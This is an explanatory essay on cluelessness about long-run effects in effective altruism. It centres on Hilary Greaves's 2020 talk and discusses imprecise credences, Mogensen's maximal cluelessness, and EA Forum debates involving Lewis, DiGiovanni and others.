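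They also argue that a society's chances of making a difference aren't that small. By their estimate, spending $1 billion on AI safety has at least a 1 in 100,000 chance of averting a catastrophe. Cycling 35 miles carries about a 1 in 1 million risk of death, and people don't consider it fanatical to wear a helmet. The reply is weaker for individuals. At the same rate, a $10,000 donation has a 1 in 10 billion chance of averting the catastrophe, and they accept that few everyday decisions depend on probabilities that small.

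The helmet comparison covers only the chance of preventing a catastrophe. The size of the payoff can also depend on small probabilities, because much of the 10²⁴ future lives may come from unlikely scenarios such as settling the galaxy. The reply therefore works best for government spending on AI safety. That spending beats malaria nets even with 10¹⁴ future lives, if extinction risk in later centuries is low and the estimates of 0.1% and 1% are roughly right.

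## Greaves's 2020 talk on evidence and cluelessness

Greaves and MacAskill counted cluelessness about long-run effects among the weak points in their case for strong longtermism. Greaves (2020) spent most of a talk on the problem at the Effective Altruism Student Summit that October. "Evidence, cluelessness and the long term" begins with ordinary charities rather than the far future. Early on, Greaves warned the students that she didn't know the answer and struggled with the problem herself.

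### Why evidence matters

The PlayPump was a children's roundabout that pumped water as it turned, meant to spare village women in rural Africa the work of pumping by hand. Funders spent millions of dollars installing thousands of them, but they turned out to be worse than the hand pumps they replaced. Greaves also mentioned free sanitary pads, which seemed like a cheap way to raise attendance because teenage girls in poor areas may miss school during their periods. At least one study found that the pads had no effect on the time children spent in school.

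Even among programmes that work, cost-effectiveness varies widely. Greaves says that in global health, a careful donor can find programmes "many hundreds of times" more cost-effective than the median one. Someone who funds a median programme therefore does less than 1% of the good that the same money could do.

As a college tutor, Greaves gave no more than £10 or £20 a month to charity because she worried that aid didn't work. Then a student told her over dinner about GiveWell, an organisation that reviews the evidence on charities, and she became willing to give about a tenth of her salary. She still thinks GiveWell's work is a great achievement, and said so before explaining what worries her about it.

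### What the evaluations leave out

A simple cost-effectiveness analysis, as Greaves uses the term, counts only a programme's immediate intended effect, such as deaths averted per dollar. It leaves out knock-on effects, which follow from the intended effect. For instance, children who stay in school longer may earn more as adults, and their country's politics may change a little. The analysis also leaves out side effects, which arise in other ways. If foreign charities run the clinics, local people may stop pressing their own government for health care.

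These effects can continue for centuries, and Greaves thinks they matter just as much as the immediate ones. If someone knew that pressing a button would set off a nuclear explosion in two thousand years and kill millions, the delay would not excuse pressing it. Nobody can wait a hundred years for the results of a randomised trial, so the evidence covers only the near term, while most of an act's value probably lies beyond it. Greaves means this as a claim about expected value as well as actual outcomes.

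She supports that claim by pointing to population size. A malaria net that saves a child adds about 60 years of life. It probably also changes the size of the next generation. The child may grow up to have children, which would make that generation larger, but parents tend to have fewer children when fewer children die, which would make it smaller. If thousands of generations are still to come, the effects on all of them should far outweigh the 60 years. Greaves doesn't know whether the population would rise or fall. She also doesn't know whether a rise would be good, since it could affect economic growth, the chance of war and the risk of human extinction.

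This argument works only if the effect on population lasts, and it may not. If saving one life adds one person to the population, and that effect fades at 1% a year (a rate from Tarsney's model, in which later events erase the effects of earlier ones), the total is only about 100 extra years of life. The link to extinction is better support. On Greaves and MacAskill's main estimate of 10²⁴ future lives, a change of 10⁻²⁰ in the probability of extinction is worth 10,000 lives, and nobody can show that a donation to a malaria charity doesn't raise or lower the probability by that much.

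### Simple and complex cluelessness

Philosophers had long worried about unpredictable consequences, but in her 2016 paper *Cluelessness*, Greaves argued that most of them had worried about the wrong cases. One such case is helping an old lady across the road. Like the decision about the barista's missing dollar, it changes who is born later, because it shifts other people's journeys by a few seconds, which is enough to change which child a couple conceives. Everything that child does is then partly a result of the help.

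These effects are unlikely to actually cancel out. If an act has 10,000 independent effects, each equally likely to be one unit good or one unit bad, their total will on average be about 80 units from zero, and this distance grows with the square root of the number of effects. So nobody can be much more than 50% confident that helping the old lady will have better consequences, over all of time, than walking past.

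Greaves says, though, that the effects do cancel in expectation. Any story in which helping leads to a murderous dictator in the 22nd century has an exact counterpart in which *not* helping does, and there is no more reason to believe one than the other. Someone who gives the two stories equal probability can ignore both and act on the foreseeable benefit to the old lady. Greaves calls this simple cluelessness and thinks it is harmless.

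The reasoning relies on a principle of indifference, under which possibilities get equal probabilities when the evidence favours none of them. Many philosophers, including James Lenman, reject the principle because it leads to contradictions unless it is restricted. For example, the probability that an unseen book is red is a half if the options are "red" and "not red", but a tenth if the options are ten named colours. Greaves accepts that the principle needs restrictions and that nobody yet knows how to state them all. But medical statistics depends on something like it, and she finds it intuitively clear that it applies to the old lady.

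Malaria nets are different because the reasons on the two sides aren't symmetrical. The arguments that the world has too many people are about different things from the arguments that it has too few. Greaves defines complex cluelessness as having some reasons to think that one act's unforeseeable effects would tend to be substantially better, some reasons to think the same of the alternative, and no clear way to weigh these reasons against each other. No plausible principle requires everyone to settle on 50% whenever a debate is inconclusive. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that the distinction between simple and complex cluelessness fails and that even the simple cases are a problem.

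### When a probability is a range

An illustrative example with invented numbers shows why this matters. A donation does 1 unit of near-term good. It also has a long-run effect, worth +100 with probability *p* and −100 otherwise. Its expected value is

1 + 100*p* − 100(1 − *p*) = 1 + 100(2*p* − 1).

If *p* is exactly 0.5, the long-run part is zero and the donation is worth 1, as in simple cluelessness. But the donation is worth 3 if *p* is 0.51 and −1 if *p* is 0.49. Better evidence about the near-term effect hardly helps. If a trial showed that the donation did 2 units of near-term good instead of 1, the break-even probability would fall only from 0.495 to 0.49.

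The donor may also have no good reason to choose any single value of *p*. Some philosophers think a rational person should then have an imprecise credence, a degree of belief represented by a range of probabilities instead of one number. If the donor can only place *p* between 0.4 and 0.6, the expected value ranges from −19 to +21, so its sign is undetermined.

The rule to maximise expected value then gives no answer, and Greaves considers three possible replacements. The most permissive allows an act unless some alternative is better at every probability in the range, so the donor may give or not give. A very restrictive rule allows an act only if no alternative is better at any probability in the range, so it forbids both. The third rule makes it indeterminate whether the donor may give. Greaves finds this one the most promising, because it comes closest to explaining why such choices feel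 so uncomfortable. Under the other two, the donor seems to be in much the same position as Buridan's ass, the donkey that starved because it couldn't choose between two equally good options, and sensible people in that position just pick one.

The donkey comparison isn't quite fair to the permissive rule. A little extra hay on one side would settle the donkey's choice, but an extra unit of near-term good would only move the donor's range to between −18 and +22, which still includes zero.

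In 80,000 Hours' *Hilary Greaves on Pascal's mugging, strong longtermism*, an interview published in the same month as the talk, Greaves called it an open question whether rational people should have imprecise credences, and said that attempts to write down a decision theory for them run into all sorts of problems. She is also unsure how deep the problem of complex cluelessness is. In her 2016 paper, she points out that choosing a degree course or deciding whether to have children has the same structure, and most people make those decisions without feeling paralysed.

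### Five responses

Greaves first considered making the cost-effectiveness analysis more sophisticated, as GiveWell has done. GiveWell's 2012 analysis of the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that distributes nets, counted little except the deaths of children under five. By 2020 it also covered non-fatal illness, stillbirths, savings on treatment, loss of immunity and mosquitoes that become resistant to insecticide. Greaves applauded this work but rejected it as a solution because it extends what we know only slightly. Even the most complicated plausible analysis would leave out nearly all the effects on population size in later generations.

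The second response she discussed was to give up on effective altruism. Someone who would make large sacrifices if confident of doing a definite amount of good might prefer to pay off the mortgage after losing that confidence. Greaves thinks this reaction is common and understandable, and she didn't want anyone shamed out of voicing it. She tentatively thinks, and hopes, that it is wrong, but she didn't argue for that view in the talk.

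Another option is to make bolder estimates, putting a best guess on everything that matters, down to the end of time, and acting on the result. In the example, a donor who guesses that *p* is 0.55 gets an expected value of 11 and gives the money. Greaves confessed to "profound discomfort" with this, because she would know that she could just as easily have made the opposite guess. A guess of 0.45 gives an expected value of −9. Bolder estimates also create a coordination problem. One donor might spend a fifth of a salary on increasing the population while another spends the same on reducing it, when they could have achieved more by agreeing on something else. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, she accepted that someone who doesn't mind arbitrary numbers can plausibly go ahead when acting alone, but the coordination problem would remain.

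The fourth response, to ignore whatever nobody can estimate, is like searching under a lamppost because the light is better there. Greaves found it very tempting but didn't think it was right, and in the interview she compared it to wishful thinking. It also doesn't really avoid bold estimates, because ignoring the long-run effect in the example gives the same answer as setting *p* to exactly 0.5.

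Greaves's own giving closely resembles the fourth response. In 2018 she told Wiblin and Harris that she based her donations on GiveWell's recommendations. She thought this was defensible for someone who judges that most of the important long-run effects come through the lives saved, and that these effects are good on balance. Worrying about cluelessness had mainly made her less confident about comparing causes, such as malaria and animal suffering. The example helps explain why. If two charities have the same long-run effect, and one does 2 units of near-term good while the other does 1, the first is better by one unit whatever *p* is. Charities working on different causes are unlikely to have the same long-run effects, so the unknown effects no longer cancel out.

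The fifth response is to "go longtermist", which Greaves called "probably my favourite". If most of the value is in the far future, a donor can aim at the far future directly and look for acts with more predictable effects on it. Her examples were reducing the risk of premature human extinction and improving political institutions that will last a very long time.

She held even this view tentatively and concluded that people need to do much more research, which is her case for global priorities research. But she also told 80,000 Hours that on some of these subjects, all the evidence she could gather in her lifetime would clearly not settle the question.

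### The same problem on both sides

Greaves argues that giving to a malaria charity doesn't avoid the problem of cluelessness, which many people think counts against longtermism because the far future is so hard to predict. A donor can predict the near-term benefit of a net but not its total benefit, which a donor who cares about all the consequences needs to know. She told 80,000 Hours that cluelessness should make both convinced longtermists and their opponents less confident. It widens the range of possible values without predictably lowering them.

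That works against someone who wants to retreat to malaria nets, but the fifth response also requires far-future acts whose effects are less obscure than those of the nets. Suppose such an act does no near-term good, and its long-run effect is also +100 or −100, but its probability of success is between 0.55 and 0.65. Its expected value is then between 10 and 30, so it is clearly better than doing nothing. If the probability is instead between 0.45 and 0.65, the expected value is between −10 and 30, and its sign is again undetermined. An act meant to improve the far future could have either range. A campaign to warn the public about engineered pandemics, for example, might give somebody the idea of making one.

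It is also uncertain whether a longer future would be a good one. *Axiological Cluelessness* (2025) finds that a strong form of ignorance about this makes work on existential risk less cost-effective than some global health charities. Working to improve the quality of the future avoids that problem, but Greaves admitted in the interview that her and MacAskill's claims about how to do it were much more speculative, and that it might be too intractable.

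The far-future act's range from 10 to 30 still overlaps with that of the malaria donation, which is worth up to 21. If the two long-run effects are independent, some combinations of probabilities therefore favour the donation, and whether a donor must choose the far-future act depends on the decision rule.

### Mogensen's maximal cluelessness

*Maximal cluelessness* (Mogensen 2019), a GPI working paper later published in the *Philosophical Quarterly*, pushed this problem much further. Andreas Mogensen compares the Against Malaria Foundation with the Make-A-Wish Foundation, which grants wishes to critically ill children. In 2013 Miles Scott, a boy who had finished treatment for leukaemia, got to be Batman's sidekick for a day in San Francisco. This cost the city about $105,000, which two donors covered. An average wish costs about $7,500, more than it costs to save a young child's life with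 malaria nets.

Most effective altruists consider this an easy choice. Mogensen argues that a person who cares only about doing the most good, impartially considered, need not prefer either the malaria charity or Make-A-Wish to the other. He claims that nearly all the difference in expected value between the two comes from long-run effects, and that the evidence about those effects is too poor to support precise probabilities. Studies disagree about how much births fall when child deaths fall. A larger population may damage the environment, but it may also produce more inventions, and either could slightly change the risk of extinction.

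The last premise is the maximality rule, the permissive rule that Greaves considered. Under this rule, a person should prefer one act to another only if the first has a higher expected value on every probability function that their evidence leaves open. Mogensen thinks the evidence leaves open at least one probability function on which the wish does more good. He admits that he can't prove this and is relying on an intuition that he considers widely shared.

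The maximality rule has odd results elsewhere. Suppose someone offers two bets in quick succession on a claim whose probability is very unclear. One pays $15 if the claim is false and loses $10 if it is true, and the other does the reverse. Taking both guarantees a profit of $5, yet the rule can permit a person to refuse both. Mogensen thinks the rival rules have faults at least as serious. One of them ranks acts by their lowest expected value in the range, which seems far too pessimistic to be rationally required.

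A slightly stricter rule would allow only acts that are best on at least one probability function, and it might rule out granting the wish. If malaria nets do harm by increasing the population, then a family planning charity should do more good than the wish. There may be a charity that directly addresses each harm the nets might do, in which case the wish would never be best. Mogensen takes this possibility seriously but doubts that suitable charities exist, since plausible programmes often fail or backfire. The PlayPump's failure gives some support to that doubt.

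The argument also threatens Greaves's fifth response. Mogensen says there is no good evidence that efforts to shape the far future achieve their aims, and none is coming. People have to rely on intuitive guesses, which have a poor record where they can be checked. He therefore doubts that far-future work is obligatory under the maximality rule, but he says the comparison needs further study. He argues this point much more briefly than his point about malaria nets.

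Mogensen claims only that nobody can rule out the maximality rule, and he is still inclined to believe the usual effective altruist conclusions. A donor who followed the rule could act on those conclusions, since it permits both giving to the malaria charity and paying for the wish. But the donor could no longer say that people who choose the wish are making a mistake.

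## How EA Forum readers answered Greaves's talk

EA Global posted the video of Greaves's talk on the EA Forum in October 2020, and a week later a reader who had found the talk especially valuable posted a transcript. A June 2025 copy of the Forum's page on Greaves lists 121 points and 83 comments for the transcript, and 8 points and one comment for the video. The video's one comment is a link to the transcript. Points come from votes, and readers vote for posts they find useful or interesting as well as posts they agree with, so the 121 points don't show that readers accepted Greaves's conclusions. None of the comments appears to be by Greaves. There is no known Forum discussion of Wilkinson's talk, though one may exist.

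### Are far-future acts any easier to judge?

Greaves's favourite response to cluelessness was to "go longtermist" and look for acts with more predictable effects on the far future. The commenter MichaelStJules often couldn't tell such acts apart from failed programmes like the PlayPump and Scared Straight, which was meant to deter young people from crime but backfired. People discovered those failures by measuring the results, which nobody can do for effects a thousand years away.

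MichaelStJules also doubted that many longtermist projects do good on balance, partly because of a belief that no number of good lives can justify even one bad life. On that view, human extinction might be good, so preventing it might do harm.

One reader replied that later generations will be able to judge today's efforts. For example, historians a few thousand years from now might work out whether an institution founded today had made a great-power war less likely. This doesn't help anyone who has to choose now. Another commenter pointed out that people in a thousand years could measure at most the first thousand years of effects.

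A better reply drew on MacAskill's argument that someone who is unsure whether extinction would be good or bad, but thinks humanity may make progress on the question, has a reason to keep humanity going in the meantime. The reader who made this reply was less sure about the chance of progress, but thought it more than negligible because population ethics is such a young subject. This is a good argument for people who are undecided, but it didn't persuade MichaelStJules, who expected never to give up the belief about bad lives and thought extinction plausibly good in expectation.

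MichaelStJules suggested hedging. A donor who worries that malaria nets will change the size of the population could also fund a family planning charity to offset the effect. The two effects have to nearly cancel. In an invented example, each charity does 1 unit of near-term good, and the expected long-run effect of the nets is between −20 and +20. If family planning has the opposite long-run effect at nine-tenths of the size, the two donations together are worth between 0 and 4. At eight-tenths, they are worth between −2 and 6, and the donor is clueless again. MichaelStJules admitted to having no idea how to hedge the effects on economic growth.

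### The argument about infinity

In the most heated exchange, which had little to do with cluelessness, a reader who was nearly certain that people should maximise total expected welfare asked what other objections to longtermism remained. MichaelStJules answered that maximising expected value may itself be irrational if there is no upper limit on how valuable an outcome can be.

The standard example is the St Petersburg game, in which a coin is tossed until it lands heads and the prize doubles with every toss. The expected prize is infinite even though any prize actually won is finite, so a person who maximises expected value would pay to swap any prize they had won for another game. A commenter called Fermi added that every act has a tiny chance of doing infinite good and a tiny chance of doing infinite harm, which leaves its expected value undefined.

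The reader replied that infinity is a contradiction and so nothing infinite exists. Suppose someone has one bag with infinitely many even-numbered marbles and another with infinitely many odd-numbered ones. Giving away both bags leaves none, and giving away one bag leaves infinitely many, so infinity minus infinity seems to have two answers. MichaelStJules answered that the result is clear once you specify which marbles are given away. Subtraction doesn't work for infinite numbers as it does for finite ones.

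MichaelStJules had the stronger argument. The reader needed the probability of infinite value to be exactly zero, since any larger probability would dominate the calculation, and an argument about marbles can't justify that much confidence. But the problem affects anyone who maximises expected value with no upper limit on value, including a donor to a malaria charity who counts all the consequences.

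### An old problem under a new name?

Another commenter voted against the transcript in the Forum's "decade review" of older posts. The commenter accused Greaves of reinventing the wheel, because military planners, risk managers and academics have studied decisions under "deep uncertainty" for decades. Greaves mentioned none of that work, and the commenter thought the talk had left EA readers very aware of the problem but unaware of the solutions. A search of the Forum had found 327 pages mentioning "cluelessness" and only 21 mentioning "robust decision making", one of the established methods.

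The first version of the review also blamed Greaves for inventing the word. A commenter called Pablo, presumably the Pablo Stafforini whose podcast later carried Wilkinson's talk, replied that philosophers had used it for decades. Another reader traced it back to at least James Lenman's work in 2000. The reviewer conceded this and edited the review, but kept the main complaint. Pablo said he wasn't aware of any existing solution to the problem Greaves had described.

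The complaint is partly right, because Greaves could have told students about this literature, and some of it would help a charity plan for several possible futures. Robust decision making looks for a plan that does acceptably well in every scenario the planners can think of. A city can plan flood defences that way because everyone agrees that flooding is bad. But part of Greaves's difficulty is that she doesn't know whether a larger population would be good or bad, and comparing plans across scenarios can't settle that.

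Another commenter objected that economists do know how population affects growth, because good models describe when it raises growth and when it lowers it. The same person was distressed that people might "no longer agree that saving lives is good". The first objection is fair, and better models would narrow one of the gaps, but a donor also needs to know the effects on war and extinction, over a much longer period than those models cover. On the second, Greaves never doubted that saving a child is good for the child, but she was unsure whether all the effects together are good.

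### Does any of this matter to a donor?

A commenter called Buck agreed with most of the talk but thought Greaves had asked the wrong question about malaria nets. Buck argued that it would be a surprising coincidence if the best way to help people now were also the best way to improve the long-term future, so a longtermist doesn't need to know whether nets do good or harm overall, because something else is probably much better.

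This is a good reason for a longtermist to stop analysing nets, but it doesn't show that the alternatives are any less obscure, and it doesn't apply to a donor who supports nets because of the children they save. One such donor wrote that nets are far easier to explain to friends and family than longtermism. Another reader asked why anyone would recommend nets without knowing whether they make the world better. The donor answered that giving is a credible commitment to altruism, and that people who already give 10% of their income are easier to interest in longtermism later. A third commenter was doing the same but worried about honesty, and suggested describing nets as the cheapest way to save a life rather than the most effective way to do good.

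### Lewis on fragile estimates

Gregory Lewis's *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility* (2023), which is also on the Forum, addresses the philosophical side of the problem. Lewis accepts that the unknown effects of a donation probably outweigh the known ones. But he defends the orthodox answer, which is to put a precise estimate, however rough, on every long-run effect and choose whatever has the highest expected value. Greaves had called this the "sceptical response" in her 2016 paper and allowed that it may be correct.

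Lewis attributes the discomfort to the fragility of these estimates, meaning that further thought would probably change them. Someone might give a 50% chance both to heads on a well-tested coin and to a win for one of two unfamiliar football teams, but a few minutes of reading about the teams could easily change the second estimate. Lewis's own example is the belief that economic growth in poorer countries is good for the long-term future. An hour, a week or a decade of work would probably shift his central estimate, even if most of the uncertainty remained.

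On this account, cluelessness should change what people study, but it doesn't call for a new theory of rational choice. Take the invented donation that does 1 unit of near-term good and has a long-run effect of +100 or −100. If the probability of each is exactly 50%, the donation is worth 1. Suppose a month of research would move the probability of the good effect to 45% or 55%, with equal chances. The donation would then be worth −9 or 11, and the donor could refuse it in the first case. The average result would be 5.5, so the research is worth 4.5 units. A month spent finding out whether the near-term benefit is 0.5 or 1.5 is worth nothing, because the donor would give either way. Lewis thinks the EA community has probably done too much of the second kind of research and too little of the first.

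The main objection is that fragility and cluelessness are different. Fragility is about how much an estimate would change with new evidence, while Greaves's problem is that the existing evidence may not support any single estimate. A Forum commenter gave the example of panpsychism, the view that consciousness exists throughout nature. People might still be quite uncertain about it after millions of years of research. An estimate of its probability might then be quite stable, but there could still be no good reason to choose 10% over 30%.

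Dunn, another Forum user, accepted that such cases may exist and read Lewis as giving practical advice to look for the important uncertainties on which people can make progress. The objection refutes the claim in the essay's title, that complex cluelessness is fragility, but not this advice.

Under Lewis's post, one reader argued that cluelessness couldn't matter to donors. If a donor can predict that malaria nets improve the far future, then something chosen for that purpose would surely do better, and the donor should fund that instead. If the donor can't predict this, the far future gives no reason to choose either way, and the donor can ignore it. Another commenter answered that this leaves out Greaves's case, in which the long-run effect has no definite expected value, which is different from an expected value of zero.

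The first reader was unpersuaded, because people with money have to do something with it and "I don't know" isn't one of the options. The reply was that a forced choice doesn't reveal a ranking. Suppose the expected values of three acts lie in these ranges:

- Act A: 5 to 50
- Act B: 100 to 105
- Act C: 1 to 1,000

B is better than A, but C can't be ranked against either. If "can't be ranked" meant "equally good", C would be equal to both, so A and B would have to be equal to each other.

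The logic is right, and the ranges can guide some decisions. The commenter's other example compared working on climate change with doing the same work and also torturing a dog. A person might be unable to say whether either option is better than doing nothing, and still be sure that the option without the torture is better than the one with it. The practical complaint is still partly right, because donors rarely face choices that easy.

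### DiGiovanni's bracketing and the newer replies

Anthony DiGiovanni, who posts on the Forum as antimonyanthony, has taken the case against precise estimates furthest. He argues that rational people needn't always have a best guess, and that if he is right about cluelessness, this undermines the reasons for working on effective altruist causes. In *antimonyanthony s shortform*, a page of his brief posts, he invited sceptics to vote on a defence of the orthodox view, which was roughly that people's discomfort with made-up numbers is no objection to judging acts by their precise expected value.

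His post "Resolving radical cluelessness with metanormative bracketing" (2025) offers a way to choose without such numbers. Most people have some credence in more than one moral view. When one view can't rank the options because of cluelessness, the person "brackets" it, or sets it aside, and chooses using the views that can. Suppose a donor gives 70% credence to impartial consequentialism, which judges an act by all its effects on everyone, and 30% to a view on which people should relieve the suffering they can foresee. Consequentialism can't rank malaria nets against granting a sick child's wish, but the second view favours the nets, so the donor funds them.

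The result looks like Greaves's fourth response, which is to ignore effects nobody can estimate, but the reasoning is different. The fourth response treats those effects as if they were worth nothing. Someone who brackets keeps them in the consequentialist calculation, accepts that the calculation has no answer, and looks elsewhere for a reason to act.

One difficulty is that a view with 1% credence could decide between two options when the view with the other 99% favours neither. A defender can reply that this doesn't go against the larger view. But a small piece of evidence might then tip the larger view slightly towards the other option and reverse the decision. The method also needs a further rule for cases where the remaining views disagree. Jim Buhler, who also writes about cluelessness on the Forum, told Milan Griffes that he wants something "different from (or more specific than)"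 this proposal and similar ones, in an exchange collected in *All of Milan Griffes's Comments + Replies*. In the meantime he favours reducing animal suffering in the short term, though he notes that cluelessness can be a problem there too.

Buhler (2025), in *An Evolutionary Argument undermining Longtermist thinking?*, gives a reason to distrust the guesses that Lewis would put into the calculation. Beliefs about what improves the far future depend on intuitions that the evidence neither clearly supports nor undermines. Evolution had no obvious way to make such intuitions reliable, since nobody's survival depended on predicting the distant future. This is a real worry about untested intuitions, but it is weaker where people can get feedback. Evolution didn't prepare people for particle physics either, but physicists had experiments to correct them.

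Magnus Vinding, on the other side of the debate, denies that the uncertainty is so complete. In *Reducing suffering given long-term cluelessness*, he agrees with DiGiovanni that anyone trying to reduce suffering on a large scale faces enormous uncertainty, but he argues that being completely clueless about the net effects of every act is a much stronger and more contentious claim. This matters because a donor who can rule out even part of the range of possible effects may be able to rank some options.

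*Why I favor fallibilism over cluelessness*, written around the time of a week of Forum discussion on the subject, compares cluelessness with radical scepticism. Nobody can prove to a determined sceptic that the external world exists, and anyone who gave up every belief a sceptic might reject would have almost none left. By the same reasoning, a donor may reasonably believe that preventing extinction is good without being able to prove it to someone who disagrees.

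The comparison works against critics who demand proof, but less well against Greaves, whose trouble with the nets was that she could just as easily have guessed the opposite. Hardly anyone is that undecided about the external world. People who find it clear that a longer future would be good can use the fallibilist reply, but it gives undecided people no reason to lean either way.
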